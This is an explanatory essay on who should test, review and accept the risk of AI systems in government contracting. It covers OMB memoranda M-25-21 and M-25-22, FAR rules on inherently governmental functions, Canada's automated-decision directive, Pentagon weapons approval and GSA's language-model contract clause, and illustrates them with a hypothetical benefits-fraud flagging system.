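# Separating risk approval from execution in contracted AI work, and the problem of self-certification

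## Who does the work, who checks it and who accepts the risk

In contracted AI work, one organisation pays another to build, run or test an artificial intelligence system. Safeguards reduce the harm such a system can cause but rarely eliminate it, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable and the work may proceed. The recorded decision is called a risk acceptance, and the person or board with authority to make or refuse it is the approving body. The operator is the party that carries out the AI work, here usually the contractor.

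The operator usually knows the system best, which is a fair argument for letting it decide. But the operator is paid when the work goes ahead, while other people bear most of the harm from a bad decision. Procurement rules, contracts and oversight bodies are therefore meant to place the decision with someone else. Whether they succeed depends both on who signs the form and on the work other people do before and after it is signed.

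### Five functions

Contracted AI work has five functions. Executing means doing the work. Producing evidence means generating the test results, logs and error counts that others can use to judge the system. Reviewing means checking whether that evidence supports the operator's claims, and the review is independent if the reviewer took no part in producing the system. Accepting the risk means deciding, in light of the review, that the work may proceed. Monitoring continues after that decision, and it is of little use unless the monitor can also stop the work.

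In a hypothetical case, a US federal benefits agency pays 100,000 claims a month and suspects that some are fraudulent. It hires an integrator, a firm that assembles and runs computer systems for clients, to operate a system that flags suspect claims. The integrator builds the system on a language model licensed from a third company, the model developer. If the system flags 2,000 claims a month and a quarter of those claims come from honest people, 500 claimants a month wait for money they are owed while someone investigates. Better testing can make the figure of 500 more certain, but the approving body still has to decide whether that many delayed payments are acceptable given the fraud the system catches.

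| Function | Who holds it | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|
| Executing | The integrator, and the model developer for the underlying model | The integrator runs the system on incoming claims; the developer trains and updates the model |
| Producing evidence | Mainly the integrator | It tests the system on old claims, using outcomes that the agency supplies and the developer's own test results for the model |
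| Reviewing | A technical team at the agency that had no hand in the design | It reruns a sample of the tests and checks whether wrong flags fall more heavily on some groups |
| Accepting the risk | A named senior official at the agency | The official signs, refuses or sets conditions |
| Monitoring with power to stop | The agency's claims office, and the integrator day to day | The claims office counts overturned flags each week and can order a suspension; the integrator watches for faults and can halt the system |

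The model developer has no contract with the agency, but it can update its model months after the official signed off, and that update can change which claims the system flags.

### What goes missing when one party holds two functions

Whoever does the work will unavoidably produce some of the evidence about it. The integrator has the logs, and an agency that refused all evidence from its operator would have very little to review. But coverage suffers, because an operator tests the things it thought of. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) measured this with AI coding agents. The study planted 46 faults in three software services and compared the building agent's tests with those of a separate AI verifier that could not see the builder's reasoning. The verifier caught more of the faults and exposed ambiguities in the specification, although it occasionally flagged correct behaviour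 as wrong. The builder's original programs were correct, but its tests missed interactions it had not considered. This is a small study of software agents, and planted faults may differ from natural ones. Still, such gaps can arise without bad faith, and there is no obvious reason why firms would be immune to them.

If the integrator also reviews its own evidence, the agency loses a second interpretation of the task. If the integrator has misunderstood what the agency means by a suspect claim, for example, the same misunderstanding shapes the system, the tests and the verdict on the tests, so the review doesn't reveal it. Reviewers can end up in a similar position by fixing what they review. Sion and April forbid their verifier to repair the defects it finds, because a verifier that repairs "becomes a second builder" and takes on the builder's incentives. An agency team that patches the integrator's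 software and later reviews it is reviewing its own work.

Combining review and risk acceptance in one role does less harm. A senior official with enough technical knowledge may examine the evidence and decide, and a small agency may have little choice. But the decision the official wants can influence the finding. An official who wants the system live by the new financial year has a reason to read 500 wrong flags as 300. Having a separate reviewer record and sign the number before the official decides makes this harder.

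The same party should not both do the work and accept the risk. When this happens, it is usually through self-certification, where the operator declares that its own system meets a requirement and nobody outside checks. Self-certification is misleading mainly because the operator has the most to gain from a favorable answer.

Several parties can share the power to stop a system without much harm. If the integrator, the claims office and the senior official can each halt the fraud system, the worst result is a needless halt that loses some time and lets some fraud through. But sharing the power to accept risk works badly, because each signatory can assume that another one checked properly. The power to stop becomes a problem when only the operator holds it, because a halt usually costs the operator money.

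### Four forms of contracted AI work

The benefits agency hired a firm to run an AI system on its behalf. If it had instead bought access to a model and had its own staff use it on claims, the seller would still train and update the model, but the agency would operate everything built around it. The agency would also have to provide the evidence about how the model handles benefit claims. The seller's general test results would not cover this particular use, though the agency might be tempted to treat them as if they did.

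A firm may also use AI in its own work without selling any. For example, the agency might hire a consultancy to examine a sample of claims by hand, and the consultants might draft their findings with a language model. The agency may not know that there is any AI risk to accept. Contract terms written for AI purchases can miss this case, sometimes deliberately. On 28 September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the US government, issued a contract clause on language models. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause applies only when the government is buying AI. It doesn't cover a contractor's internal tools unless the contractor delivers them to the government, the government accesses them or the contracting officer decides otherwise. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language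 Model Procurements* (2026), language-model functionality must be a "material feature" of the purchase for the clause to apply, and government data must go directly into the model or come out of it.

If a contract included the clause, the fraud-flagging system would meet both conditions. The agency could then produce some of the evidence itself, by running its own automated assessments of the model, and could suspend the model's use at any time. The consultancy's drafting tool would fall outside the clause, which would give the agency neither power over it. Both situations can arise under one contract, for instance if the integrator runs the fraud system and also writes its monthly progress reports with a chatbot.

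The remaining form is hiring a firm to test AI. The contractor delivers evidence, or a review of somebody else's evidence. An outside assessor is a separate organisation that checks the operator's claims this way. Testing is also AI work and has its own risks. A tester who feeds real claimants' records into a model, or lets the system act on live payments, can do damage before anyone has approved the system for use, so somebody must accept the risk of the test too.

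### Separation of duties and independence

Dividing tasks between people to prevent error and abuse is much older than AI. Accountants call it separation of duties, the principle that no single person should control a transaction from beginning to end. A clerk who can both add a supplier to the books and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay it. If two people handle those tasks, they would have to collude to commit the fraud, and the second person can catch the first's honest mistakes. Security teams apply the same principle to computer systems. The programmer who writes a change does not release it to the live system, and the administrator who grants access rights does not control the logs that record their use.

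Separation of duties takes extra staff and time, so small organisations often settle for checking transactions afterwards. It guards against one person acting alone but does much less when both people want the same outcome, which is an important weakness in contracted work. The integrator can assign testing and approval to different employees, but everyone involved may still want the agency to pay the invoice.

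Engineers dealt with this by asking about organisations as well as individuals. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, covers the checking of systems, software and hardware in Standard 1012, most recently in the edition from IEEE (2025). The subject of the standard is verification and validation, meaning checks that the products of each development activity conform to its requirements and that the finished product serves its intended use. Sion and April summarise the three dimensions of independence that IEEE distinguishes for whoever does the checking:

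- Technical independence: the checkers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence: they answer to an organisation separate from the developers and from the managers of the programme, and they choose what to examine and how.
- Financial independence: the developer does not control their budget.

A reviewer can have one of the three kinds of independence (technical, managerial and financial) without the others. The integrator's own quality department may have only technical independence. An outside laboratory hired by the integrator can have some managerial independence as well, but the integrator pays it and may not hire it again. A laboratory hired by the agency can have all three, provided that its money and instructions do not come from the office whose reputation depends on launching the fraud system. That office may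 want a favourable answer as much as the integrator does.

A checker who is fully independent on all three counts may still miss what the builder missed. Sion and April cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately developed versions of a program tend to fail in correlated ways. Two firms that read the same ambiguous definition of a suspect claim may well misread it in the same way.

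### Inherently governmental functions

In the United States, federal law limits what an agency can hand to a contractor. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must perform it. The definition includes functions that require discretion in applying government authority or value judgments in making decisions for the government.

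The working rule is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, which bars agencies from using contracts to perform inherently governmental functions and gives a long list of examples. The codified version is *Subpart 7.5* (2026). Since 2025, the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, has also published replacement texts that differ little in substance and that agencies can adopt as "deviations" until formal rulemaking is complete. Virtually all agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), so the text for most contracting officers to follow is Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul*. A proposed rule of June 2026, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), would move the subject to subpart 37.3, alongside other rules on service contracts. In November 2026 an official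 at the Office of Management and Budget still described the rewrite as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

Accepting the risk of a system is not on the list. The list is explicitly incomplete, though, and it has some close relatives of risk acceptance, among them determining agency policy, approving the documents that define a contract's requirements and evaluation criteria, and "accepting or rejecting contractor products or services". The last of these looks like the answer, but it is not quite. Accepting a product in the procurement sense means agreeing that the contractor delivered what the contract called for. If the contract allows a quarter of flags to be wrong, the fraud system conforms, and the agency may still conclude that 500 delayed payments a month are too many. The stronger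 argument goes through the statutory definition, since weighing honest claimants' delays against recovered money on the government's behalf is about as clear a value judgment as an official makes. On that reading a federal agency cannot contract out risk acceptance, although the conclusion is an inference from the definition, with no express entry behind it. (Separate federal policy deals with high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.)

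The *FAR Overhaul* text does generally allow contractors to evaluate another contractor's performance, provide inspection services and help with the technical evaluation of proposals. It warns, however, that such work can become a function reserved for the government, depending on how the parties carry it out. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended a similar split for AI in its Biden-era paper *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*. Outside auditors could help assess suppliers, but the government would give final approval.

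The harder problem is an official who signs the approval but no longer makes the decision in practice. Before a service contract goes out, the agency must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. That assessment should emphasise how far the circumstances restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of officials who use the contractor's work. If the integrator designs the tests, summarises the results and drafts the approval memo, and nobody on the official's staff can question any of it, the integrator has for practical purposes accepted the risk, even though the official signs. The FAR Council's June proposal would partly address this problem by requiring agencies to assign enough qualified employees to oversee contractors, particularly where the work supports government decisions, and to ensure that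 documents a contractor produced clearly mark or disclose its involvement.

What happens after the system flags a claim also matters. The list of inherently governmental functions includes controlling and disbursing public funds and holding administrative hearings that affect eligibility for government programmes, but exempts the routine examination of vouchers and invoices. A system that sorts claims for an agency employee to review seems to be permitted. If a flag stops the payment automatically and no employee reviews it, the integrator is much closer to controlling public money, even though the software may be identical.

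All of this applies only to federal service contracts. A state benefits office or a private insurer that hired the same integrator would need another basis for keeping the decision to itself, and in many cases the contract would have to provide it.

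## How a government approves the risk of an AI system

Since April 2025, the approval procedure for the benefits agency in the example has come from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which OMB issued as memorandum M-25-21. OMB, the Office of Management and Budget, is the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The memorandum covers AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires, and AI that someone else develops or uses on the agency's behalf, so it still covers the fraud system when the agency hires an integrator. But the heavier duties apply only to high-impact AI, and the agency itself decides which of its systems are high-impact.

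### From determination to signature

OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The list includes patient diagnosis, screening for federal jobs and "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services", so the fraud system is presumed high-impact. An official who disagrees must send a written determination to the Chief AI Officer, whom every agency must appoint to promote and oversee its use of AI. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the determination at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of it with the reasons.

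If the system stays in the category, the agency tests it before deployment and prepares a plan for reducing the risks. It also writes an impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, expected benefit, data quality, likely effects on privacy and civil rights, costs and reassessment schedule. An independent reviewer then looks for concerns or gaps in the assessment. The reviewer must belong to the agency but have had no part in developing the system. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person who signs to accept the risk.

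Some duties continue after the signature. The agency has to monitor the system for harmful effects, train the staff who use its output, and give people affected by it a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It must also plan to reassess the system after a significant modification, including any update that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The model developer's update in the fraud example would trigger a reassessment if someone at the agency noticed it. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency has to stop using it.

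None of this replaces the authorization to operate, an older approval that OMB's Circular A-130 requires for federal information systems. In it, an official accepts the security and privacy risk of running the system. OMB is right to keep the two decisions separate, because a system can be very hard to hack and still delay payments to 500 honest claimants a month.

### Where the separation is thin

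The reviewer has roughly what IEEE calls technical independence, but need not have managerial or financial independence. The same manager may supervise the reviewer and the team that wants the system, and the same budget may pay for both. The reviewer examines the impact assessment, and OMB doesn't require anyone to rerun the tests behind it. The signing official doesn't have to answer the reviewer's comments either. A reviewer with a veto would in effect be accepting the risk, so it makes sense that the official can overrule an objection. But a short written reply would take little time, and people could later use it to check whether the official had understood the problem.

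The Biden administration's earlier memorandum, M-24-10, placed the review higher up, with the Chief AI Officer or an advisory board, according to Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026). The current rule also allows other internal reviewers but excludes the integrator's own staff, and that exclusion is probably the firmest limit in the procedure. Agencies may struggle to find a suitable employee. Some officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, that they had difficulty getting AI experts even to evaluate contractors' proposals, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

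The rule on testing gives the contractor a much larger role. An agency often has no access to the source code, the model or the data, so OMB requires it to test some other way. One suggested method is to query the system and observe the outputs, which lets the agency run the test itself. Another is to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. For the fraud system, the agency might send the integrator 10,000 old claims and receive a report that the system flagged 200 of them, 50 wrongly. The integrator would have run the test on its own machines and chosen the model version and settings.

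The agency can make this safer by withholding the true outcomes from the integrator and scoring the flags itself, though the memorandum doesn't require it to. In its procurement advice, OMB recommends checking that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, but the agency needs some access to the vendor's work to do so. That access depends largely on the contract, the subject of a companion memorandum, M-25-22.

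Vendor-run testing could affect many systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of agencies' inventories of their AI uses, found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave development details. Most entries lacked these details, so the true share could be different.

### Deciding at the lowest appropriate level

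OMB tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, assess, mitigate and accept the risk of AI. It regards much AI governance as a bottleneck and wants agency heads to delegate risk acceptance mainly so that officials can act quickly, with safeguards in proportion to the risk. In two footnotes, it also encourages agencies to give the job to whoever is accountable for the system's mission outcome.

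Having the programme head approve the risk has some advantages besides speed. The head of the fraud programme knows how a delayed payment affects a claimant and how much the agency loses to fraud, and will have to explain any failure. A central board that sees forty systems a year would know less about each and might rely more on the contractor's summary.

"Mission outcome" may mean money recovered. An official whose performance is reviewed on recovered money but not on delayed payments has a personal reason to accept those delays. The same official may have commissioned the system and helped design it, because OMB bars the reviewer, but not the person who signs, from having worked on its development.

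Langevin's main objection concerns capacity. Some Chief AI Officers are career officials with dedicated staff, while others hold the post temporarily or alongside an unrelated job. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises offenders, was still developing its procedures for high-impact AI when it published its compliance plan. Langevin expects protection to depend on an agency's resources, including at agencies whose tools matter most to people on low incomes. She also cites a 2023 study of earlier federal AI rules, in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions. Her worry about capacity is fair, but it applies to more than delegation, because a more central procedure would also need people to carry it out.

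### Pilots and waivers

An agency can run a high-impact system without the minimum practices if it is a pilot. OMB requires the pilot to be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go forward. The agency should let people who interact with the system opt out when possible, and should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. At the rate assumed earlier, a pilot of the fraud system on 5,000 claims a month would wrongly delay about 25 payments each month, and letting claimants opt out would defeat its purpose.

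A waiver excuses a system from one or more requirements after the pilot stage. The Chief AI Officer grants it, in coordination with other officials, after a written risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer may do so only if meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and can revoke it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow. An agency with no active waivers or determinations must state that publicly.

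OMB forbids Chief AI Officers from delegating the waiver decision. A programme official may therefore accept the risk of a system that has gone through every step, but only the agency's top AI official can allow a step to be skipped. This arrangement is sensible, but the Chief AI Officer is also supposed to promote AI adoption, and nobody outside the agency has to agree before a waiver takes effect.

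Agencies have disclosed very few waivers. According to Langevin, the Labor Department and the offender supervision agency did not expect to issue any. The General Services Administration sends waiver requests to a senior board as well as to its Chief AI Officer. A low number of waivers is reassuring only if agencies are meeting the requirements, and there are easier ways to avoid those requirements than requesting a waiver.

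### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop, a trade news site, contacted 28 agencies around that date and reported widely varying answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review had not been completed and the monitoring procedures were still in development.

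The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help staff review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. It also reclassified four other uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, which exempted them from the requirements. If the VA really stopped using those four, it did what OMB asked.

Reclassification is harder to judge. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and the agency's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Energy Department removed the label from two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That change may well have been correct, because a general office assistant is an odd candidate for the label. The department also reported one of the few waivers FedScoop found,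 which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. But in the same entry, the department classed the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver.

Five departments neither replied nor published an update: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security.

Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses among more than 3,600 in the 2025 federal inventories, and more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. The VA reported 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive (2026). Agencies fill in these records themselves. They may have done work that they didn't record, and a completed field is little evidence that the work was done well. Full compliance with OMB's government-wide guidance would still leave gaps. GAO found that, as of January 2026, the guidance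 did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. It had filled in most of the missing risk information for its 50-plus high-impact uses, but some entries had become less informative, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk information it had entered earlier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement relabelled a licence plate tool as a pilot, although the department's own entry listed the tool as in operation since September 2025, and deleted every safeguard field. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that the department's records contain less information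 when it lowers its view of a risk.

The rules give agencies an incentive to remove the high-impact label, which helps to explain this. A system that keeps the label needs tests, a reviewer and a signature, while one that loses it needs only a written determination. The agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether it is necessary. The department did improve some entries, however. It raised a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration to high-impact and described the safeguards, and it properly explained why it downgraded a search tool for visa records.

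### The argument over "principal basis"

Most disputes about reclassification are about whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not. Many agencies said this was because the AI was not the principal basis for any decision. Brookings found the same reason given for more than half of 32 downgrades between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, though most of the systems it could match across the two kept their status.

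Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the test was "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be simpler to apply and harder to evade, but it would also cover many minor tools and leave reviewers less time for the dangerous ones.

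In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring policy, encouraged agencies to use the narrower reading. Screening applicants is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, but OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) concludes that AI support for screening is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying documents, evaluates the reasoning and decides on that basis. The official's own review then justifies the decision, so the AI summary is no longer a principal basis for it. If officials merely ratify what the AI produced, OPM tells agencies to treat the use as high-impact. The memo is OPM's opinion, developed in consultation with OMB, and agencies must still make their own determinations.

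In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will plainly influence who gets hired. Another problem is that the exemption depends on officials reading the files, yet it frees the system from the minimum practices, including the independent review that might have discovered whether they do. OPM tries to address this by requiring sampling and a record of the official's own conclusion. But an official with 300 applications and a good AI summary of each will be tempted to skip the applications, and the record may look much the same either way.

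The fraud system shows a limit to the argument. Suppose an agency employee examines every flagged claim before refusing payment. The refusal then rests on the employee's judgment, but payment to the claimant stopped when the system flagged the claim. The AI output is the only basis for that delay, and therefore the principal one.

These rules were still in force in autumn 2026. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It leaves earlier regulations, contracts and other documents unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026). National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) reports that agencies don't have to reissue old policies, but that the president's science adviser has 60 days to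 propose a legal definition of the new term. A different definition could eventually change which systems federal policy covers.

### Canada's sliding scale

Canada sets the level of approval an automated system needs according to how much harm the system could do. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, requires this in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before using an automated system, a department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The Treasury Board has amended the directive several times since 2019. The original 2019 text set out the scale as follows.

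| Level | Typical effects of the decisions | Peer review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert source | No special approval |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert source | The deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two expert sources, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal | The Treasury Board itself |

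Here, as the stakes rise, the decision is made by people further from the programme. Ministers outside the department would have to approve the risk of a level IV system, whereas under M-25-21 an agency could let a programme manager make the same decision. The peer reviewer can also come from outside government, for example from a university or a specialist firm. This lets a department find expertise it lacks, although it may also be paying the reviewer. A 2023 amendment requires departments to publish the review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into production.

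The directive also largely avoids the argument over "principal basis", because it covers technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. It requires a human to make the final decision for the riskiest systems, those at levels III and IV, whereas OPM treats human involvement as grounds for taking a system out of the risk category.

However, Canada has not removed the first conflict of interest. The department that wants the system answers the questionnaire, and a slightly optimistic answer about reversibility can lower the system from level III to level II, so the department's top official never has to approve it. The benefits agency could reasonably argue that a delayed payment is reversible because the claimant eventually gets the money, but a claimant who missed rent while waiting might dispute that.

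### Weapons and the limits on contractors in testing

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems. In June 2026 the president directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to form deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The main policy for autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, places the approval decision about as far from the contractor as an organisation can.

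Under the January 2023 version, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human intervention generally needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the group decides again. The early review matters because officials find it much harder to refuse a weapon after years of spending. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

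Senior approvers still depend on evidence produced at lower levels, and for major weapons programmes Congress has restricted who may produce it. Operational testing tries out a system under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code bars employees of the system's contractor from helping to conduct these tests for major programmes. It exempts those who would operate, maintain or support the system in combat, since a test without them would be unrealistic. It also limits the use of advisory firms that worked on the same system. The contractor still does much of the earlier, developmental testing.

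If the benefits agency followed this rule, it would need its own testers and a way to run its test claims through the system without the integrator's help. This is expensive, but Congress accepted the expense for major weapons programmes. The rule may not cover AI software that the Pentagon buys in smaller contracts.

Independent testing requires enough staff as well as a legal mandate. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. A programme cannot normally enter full-rate production before that report. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 people to 46, calling the functions he was cutting redundant and not required by law. The armed services' own test agencies still run the tests, and contractors are still barred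 from conducting them. But about half as many people now check the plans and results for the Pentagon's leaders, who may not notice the loss until those reviewers miss a weak test.

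## What a contract must give the approving body

The official who accepts the fraud system's risk can give orders to the agency's staff but not to the integrator. M-25-21 binds the agency, while the integrator owes the agency only what the law and the contract require. If the contract doesn't cover testing, the integrator may keep the agency's testers out or charge extra to let them in. The official must then either accept the risk based on the integrator's own claims or reject a system the agency has already paid for, and accepting is much easier.

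OMB director Vought's (2025) memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, lists the terms that agencies should put into their AI contracts. It covers solicitations issued from 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency uses an option to extend after that date. It excludes national security systems, common commercial software with embedded AI, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its own work.

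Under OMB's list, contracts must let the agency test and monitor the system, and must protect the agency from becoming dependent on one vendor. But OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and only asks them to consider requiring notice of new features. The list includes no express duty to report incidents or right to suspend the system.

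An agency has the most bargaining power before it awards the contract. M-25-22 therefore directs agencies to warn bidders, when practicable, that a planned use is high-impact, and to test competing systems as far as practicable while evaluating proposals. After award, an agency usually has to give something in return for a new right. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers add new GSA terms to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration". In contract law, consideration is something of value given in exchange.

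### Testing with data the vendor has not seen

M-25-22 requires vendors to give agencies the access and time they need for an independent evaluation, and suggests repeating it quarterly or twice a year. The agency must use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not see it. An integrator that has seen the 10,000 test claims can adjust the system until it does well on them, perhaps without meaning to cheat, and the result then shows very little about how the system will handle next month's claims.

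Keeping the data secret is harder if the system runs on the vendor's machines, because the agency has to send the claims there to test the system. The agency can still withhold the true outcomes, mix test claims with live ones so that the integrator can't tell them apart, and use new test claims in each round.

Agencies may instead let the vendor do the testing "when most appropriate". They must then monitor the testing closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. OMB doesn't define when vendor testing is appropriate, and an agency without testers will probably judge it appropriate often. A right to test is also of little use to an agency without people to do the testing, and GAO reported a shortage of AI experts.

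The contract must also describe the vendor's own test procedures, and it must not stop the agency from sharing the results internally. This guarantee is modest, because a vendor could still insist that the results stay inside the agency, and claimants' advocates would then never see them.

### From the March draft to the September clause

GSA's clause on language models, 552.239-7001, contains many of these rights. GSA circulated an early version in January 2026 and a fuller draft in March, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" but did not define the phrase. Contractors had two weeks to comment. After strong objections, GSA published a narrower draft in June. GSA's *General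 Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) set 3 August as the deadline for comments.

GSA issued the current version of the clause on 28 September as a class deviation from its buying rules. It stays in effect until GSA withdraws or codifies it. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it in new solicitations from 19 October. GSA still has to carry out formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment.

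| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Contracts under which a language model will process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Model changes | Advance notice, with access to the old and new models together | Notice, with reasonable efforts to provide an overlap of 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones | 30 days' written notice before a material change |
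| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours any incident affecting a firm that handles government data | Report within 72 hours an incident affecting the model that may also affect government data |
| Suspension | For non-compliance or performance problems | Until the contractor has dealt with the performance problems | At any time |
| Subcontractors | Prime contractor answers for them | Four sets of terms, one for each role in the supply chain | Terms pass to subcontractors that handle government data |

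Much of the industry's complaint was about being held responsible for someone else's product. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the June draft treated contractors as if they owned and ran the model, when most integrate or merely use one. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT, 2026) worried about the burden on small firms and about terms that override a supplier's ordinary commercial conditions. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) noted that the March draft similarly broke with GSA's practice of accepting commercial software terms.

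These complaints about cost are reasonable, but an agency that accepts a supplier's standard terms also accepts whatever testing and update provisions they contain, and suppliers rarely write those with a benefits office in mind. According to Mondaq, the September clause still overrides the contractor's commercial agreements.

For the official who signs, the valuable part of the June draft is its control over the AI system. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) criticised the draft for controlling the system as well as the data, which is a fair point given the clause's title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems".

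Other critics worried about political misuse. The earlier drafts listed "unbiased AI principles" and would have punished contractors for breaking them. The September clause asks only for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. An agency could use a right to test for such content to justify punishing a supplier it dislikes. But the same right lets the agency measure wrongly delayed payments, so the vague wording is a reason to define the tests in the contract rather than stop testing.

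The clause applies only to language models, and only to GSA's own purchases and the large catalogue contracts that GSA negotiates for other agencies to order from. The benefits agency would have to write its own terms, using M-25-22 as a guide, if it bought the fraud system under its own contract or if the integrator used a conventional statistical model.

### When the model changes after approval

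Suppose the senior official approved the fraud system in March, with its 500 wrong flags a month. On 1 June the model developer releases an update that makes the model more likely to flag people who have moved house several times. Wrong flags rise to 900 a month. The integrator sees the release notes but doesn't connect them with the fraud system until 22 June, when its staff notice how many flags the claims office is overturning. By then the system in use has differed from the approved one for three weeks, and about 280 more claimants have had their payments delayed than the official agreed to.

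The GSA clause requires the integrator to give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This works well for changes the integrator plans, because the agency has a month to rerun its tests and the official can decide again before any claimant is affected. But the integrator can't give advance notice of a change it discovers three weeks after it happens.

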